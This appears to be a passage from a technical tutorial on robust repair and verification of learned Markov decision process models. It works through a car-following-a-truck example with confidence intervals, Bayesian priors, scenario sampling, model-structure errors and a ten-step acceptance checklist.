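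For following the truck, the 200 recorded steps give these 95% confidence intervals:

- Behind: 0.74 to 0.85
- Clear: 0.14 to 0.26
- Collision: 0 to 0.028

The lowest values add up to 0.88, which leaves 0.12. Of this, 0.028 goes to "collision" and 0.092 to "behind", so the worst row is 0.832, 0.14 and 0.028. With this row, a car that always follows collides with probability 0.028/0.168, or about 0.167, compared with the original estimate of 0.025.

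Intervals allow several entries to be extreme at once, even if that combination is implausible given the data. An MDP with convex uncertainty replaces the intervals with another convex set, such as the set of all rows with a G of at most 5.99. Finding the worst row is then a convex optimisation problem.

| Probability of ever colliding | Estimate | Worst case with intervals | Range with G ≤ 5.99 |
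|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 0.025 | 0.167 | 0.0005 to 0.135 |
| Always overtake | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.011 to 0.132 |

The limit of 0.03 lies inside both ranges, so we can't tell from the data whether either policy satisfies the property. In the worst case, following is no longer the safer choice. Only 40 of the recorded following steps ended in "clear" or "collision", compared with 80 of the overtaking steps, so we know less about how following ends.

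More data narrows the ranges. Suppose the chance of staying behind is known to be 0.8. A car that always follows then meets the limit if its collision probability is at most 0.006 per step. To show this with 95% confidence, the engineer needs 498 steps of following without a collision. If the true collision probability is 0.005, collisions will occur, and the engineer needs about 13,500 steps to show that it is below 0.006.

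A robust repair chooses the controller's parameters so that the property holds for every environment in the uncertainty set. No such repair exists for the truck with the present data, which is a reason to record more test drives before changing the policy.

Jansen and colleagues note that interval models, unlike parametric models, can't express that several transitions depend on the same quantity. The bounds from interval models can therefore be much too pessimistic, as can those from parameter lifting.

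### Sampling from a distribution of environments

A different approach is to put a probability distribution on the unknown parameters and estimate how likely the property is to hold. In Bayesian statistics, this distribution combines the observed counts with a prior, which describes what one assumes before seeing the data.

The result can depend strongly on the prior when the data contain few bad events. For a car that always follows, a standard prior that adds 1 to each count gives a 35% probability that the collision risk is at most 0.03, while a prior that adds nothing gives 70%. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* addresses this with two estimators, one based on conservative Bayesian inference and one on a set of priors. Both estimators learn transition probabilities from operational data, so the analysis can continue while the robot is running.

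For larger models, one can draw environments from the distribution and run an ordinary model checker on each. The guarantee has the same form as for random samples from a region, except that the small fraction that may violate the property is a fraction of the distribution's probability rather than of the region's volume. Badings and colleagues studied guarantees of this kind for MDPs with uncertain parameters.

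Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, extend the idea to several requirements at once. They ask how many random tests are needed to find the requirements that some parameter values violate. If a random environment violates requirement j with probability pⱼ, the expected number of such requirements that k tests miss is

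Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ)ᵏ.

Suppose random environments violate three requirements with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 respectively. After 300 tests, the expected number of requirements whose violations are still undiscovered is about 0.05, nearly all of it due to the first. The formula holds even if the same environment violates several requirements.

In practice, nobody knows the probabilities pⱼ in advance, so Chi and colleagues first compute a PAC approximation for each requirement, with the same sample bound as for a single property. The polynomial and its margin give a region that should contain all but a small share of the violations. The combined guarantee adds this approximation error to the risk that the random tests miss a region.

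The polynomials could overfit at the sample sizes required by the bound, so the experiments used a modified fit without the PAC guarantee. Chi and colleagues then checked the resulting regions with independent samples, a sensible precaution for anyone who uses a fitted approximation to accept a repair.

The distribution needs as much justification as the model. Chi and colleagues used a uniform distribution in their experiments and state that it doesn't represent measured operating conditions. Even if 99% of a uniform distribution satisfies a property, the real environment may lie in the remaining 1%. DiPS, a tool they describe as related work, instead divides the parameter space of a Markov chain into boxes and classifies them using confidence intervals from observed data.

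### Errors that new probabilities can't correct

All these guarantees assume that the model has the right states and transitions and that the property expresses what its author meant.

**Missing states.** A learned model contains only the states and transitions that appear in the data. If a tyre failure occurs in 1% of runs, a log of 300 runs has about a 5% chance of containing none. Repair keeps the model's graph fixed, so it can't add the failure. If every tyre failure leads to a crash, the true crash risk can be up to one percentage point higher than the computed risk.

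**Coarse abstraction.** Merging wet and dry roads into one state can hide a large risk. Suppose an overtaking attempt ends in a collision with probability 0.02 on a dry road and 0.12 on a wet one, and 80% of the recorded attempts were on dry roads. The learned value is then 0.04. In the model, a car that always overtakes has a 5% chance of a collision, but on a wet day the true figure is 15%. Splitting the state and learning the rows separately helps. Where that isn't possible, intervals can cover the differences. *Verified Probabilistic Policies* (2022) takes this approach to neural network policies, using interval MDPs as abstractions to obtain probabilistic guarantees on their behavior.

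**Non-Markov behaviour.** The model assumes that the next step depends only on the current state and action, which we can test using the log. Suppose half of the 200 following steps came right after the car caught up with the truck, and 29 of these led to a clear road. Of the other 100 steps, only 10 did. A likelihood-ratio test for equal probabilities in the two groups gives G ≈ 11.9, well above the 5% critical value of 3.84. The state "behind" should then become two states, one for a car that has just arrived and one for a car that has been waiting.

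A formal property can itself be wrong. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) recommends formal specifications to remove the ambiguity in the phrase "as desired", but its own example contains a faulty formula. A robot in an office must never visit the conference room while it is occupied. The printed formula amounts to "always occupied ⇒ not in the conference room", without brackets. By the usual convention, "always" applies only to "occupied", so the formula requires only that the robot not start in the conference room if that room is occupied forever. The robot starts in the storage room, so it satisfies this reading whatever it does later. The intended formula is "always (occupied ⇒ not in the conference room)".

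A correct formula can also have the wrong scope. If it limits the probability of a collision to 3% per manoeuvre, a car that performs 100 independent manoeuvres at this limit has only about a 5% chance of avoiding one throughout.

Monitoring can catch some of these errors after deployment. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* starts with several possible models and monitors whether the system's behaviour agrees with them. The learned policy takes actions meant to rule out wrong models, which lets it relax safety restrictions that only those models required. For a repaired MDP, a simpler monitor could raise an alarm when the system makes a transition missing from the model or when the observed transition frequencies drift from the learned ones.

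### An acceptance checklist

Before relying on a repaired model, an engineer can go through these checks in order:

1. **Ownership.** Mark each changed probability as belonging to the controller or the environment. If a change belongs to the environment, treat it as a design target and name the physical change that should achieve it.
2. **Feasibility of the policy.** Confirm that some policy produces every repaired row that the controller is supposed to carry out, and that the policy uses only information available to the controller.
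3. **Exact check.** Run an ordinary model checker on the rounded values that will go into the system.
4. **Other requirements.** Check the remaining safety and liveness properties, and compare the expected reward before and after the repair.
5. **Fit to the data.** Compute G from the complete original log for every environment probability that the repair changed. If the value is above the threshold, reject the claim that the repaired model describes the present system.
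6. **Estimation error.** Check the property over the whole range that the data allow, including the rows that the repair didn't change. If it fails somewhere in that range, collect more data or choose a more cautious repair.
7. **Model structure.** Look for missing failures, states that combine different conditions, and next steps that depend on the past.
8. **Meaning of the property.** Test the formula on a few runs that should satisfy it and a few that should violate it. Make sure that the limit covers the right period of use.
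9. **New evidence.** Test the repaired system on runs that played no part in the learning or the repair, and compare the observed failures with the predicted number.
10. **Expiry.** Write down which changes to the policy, the hardware or the surroundings make the guarantee invalid, and repeat the checks when one of them occurs.
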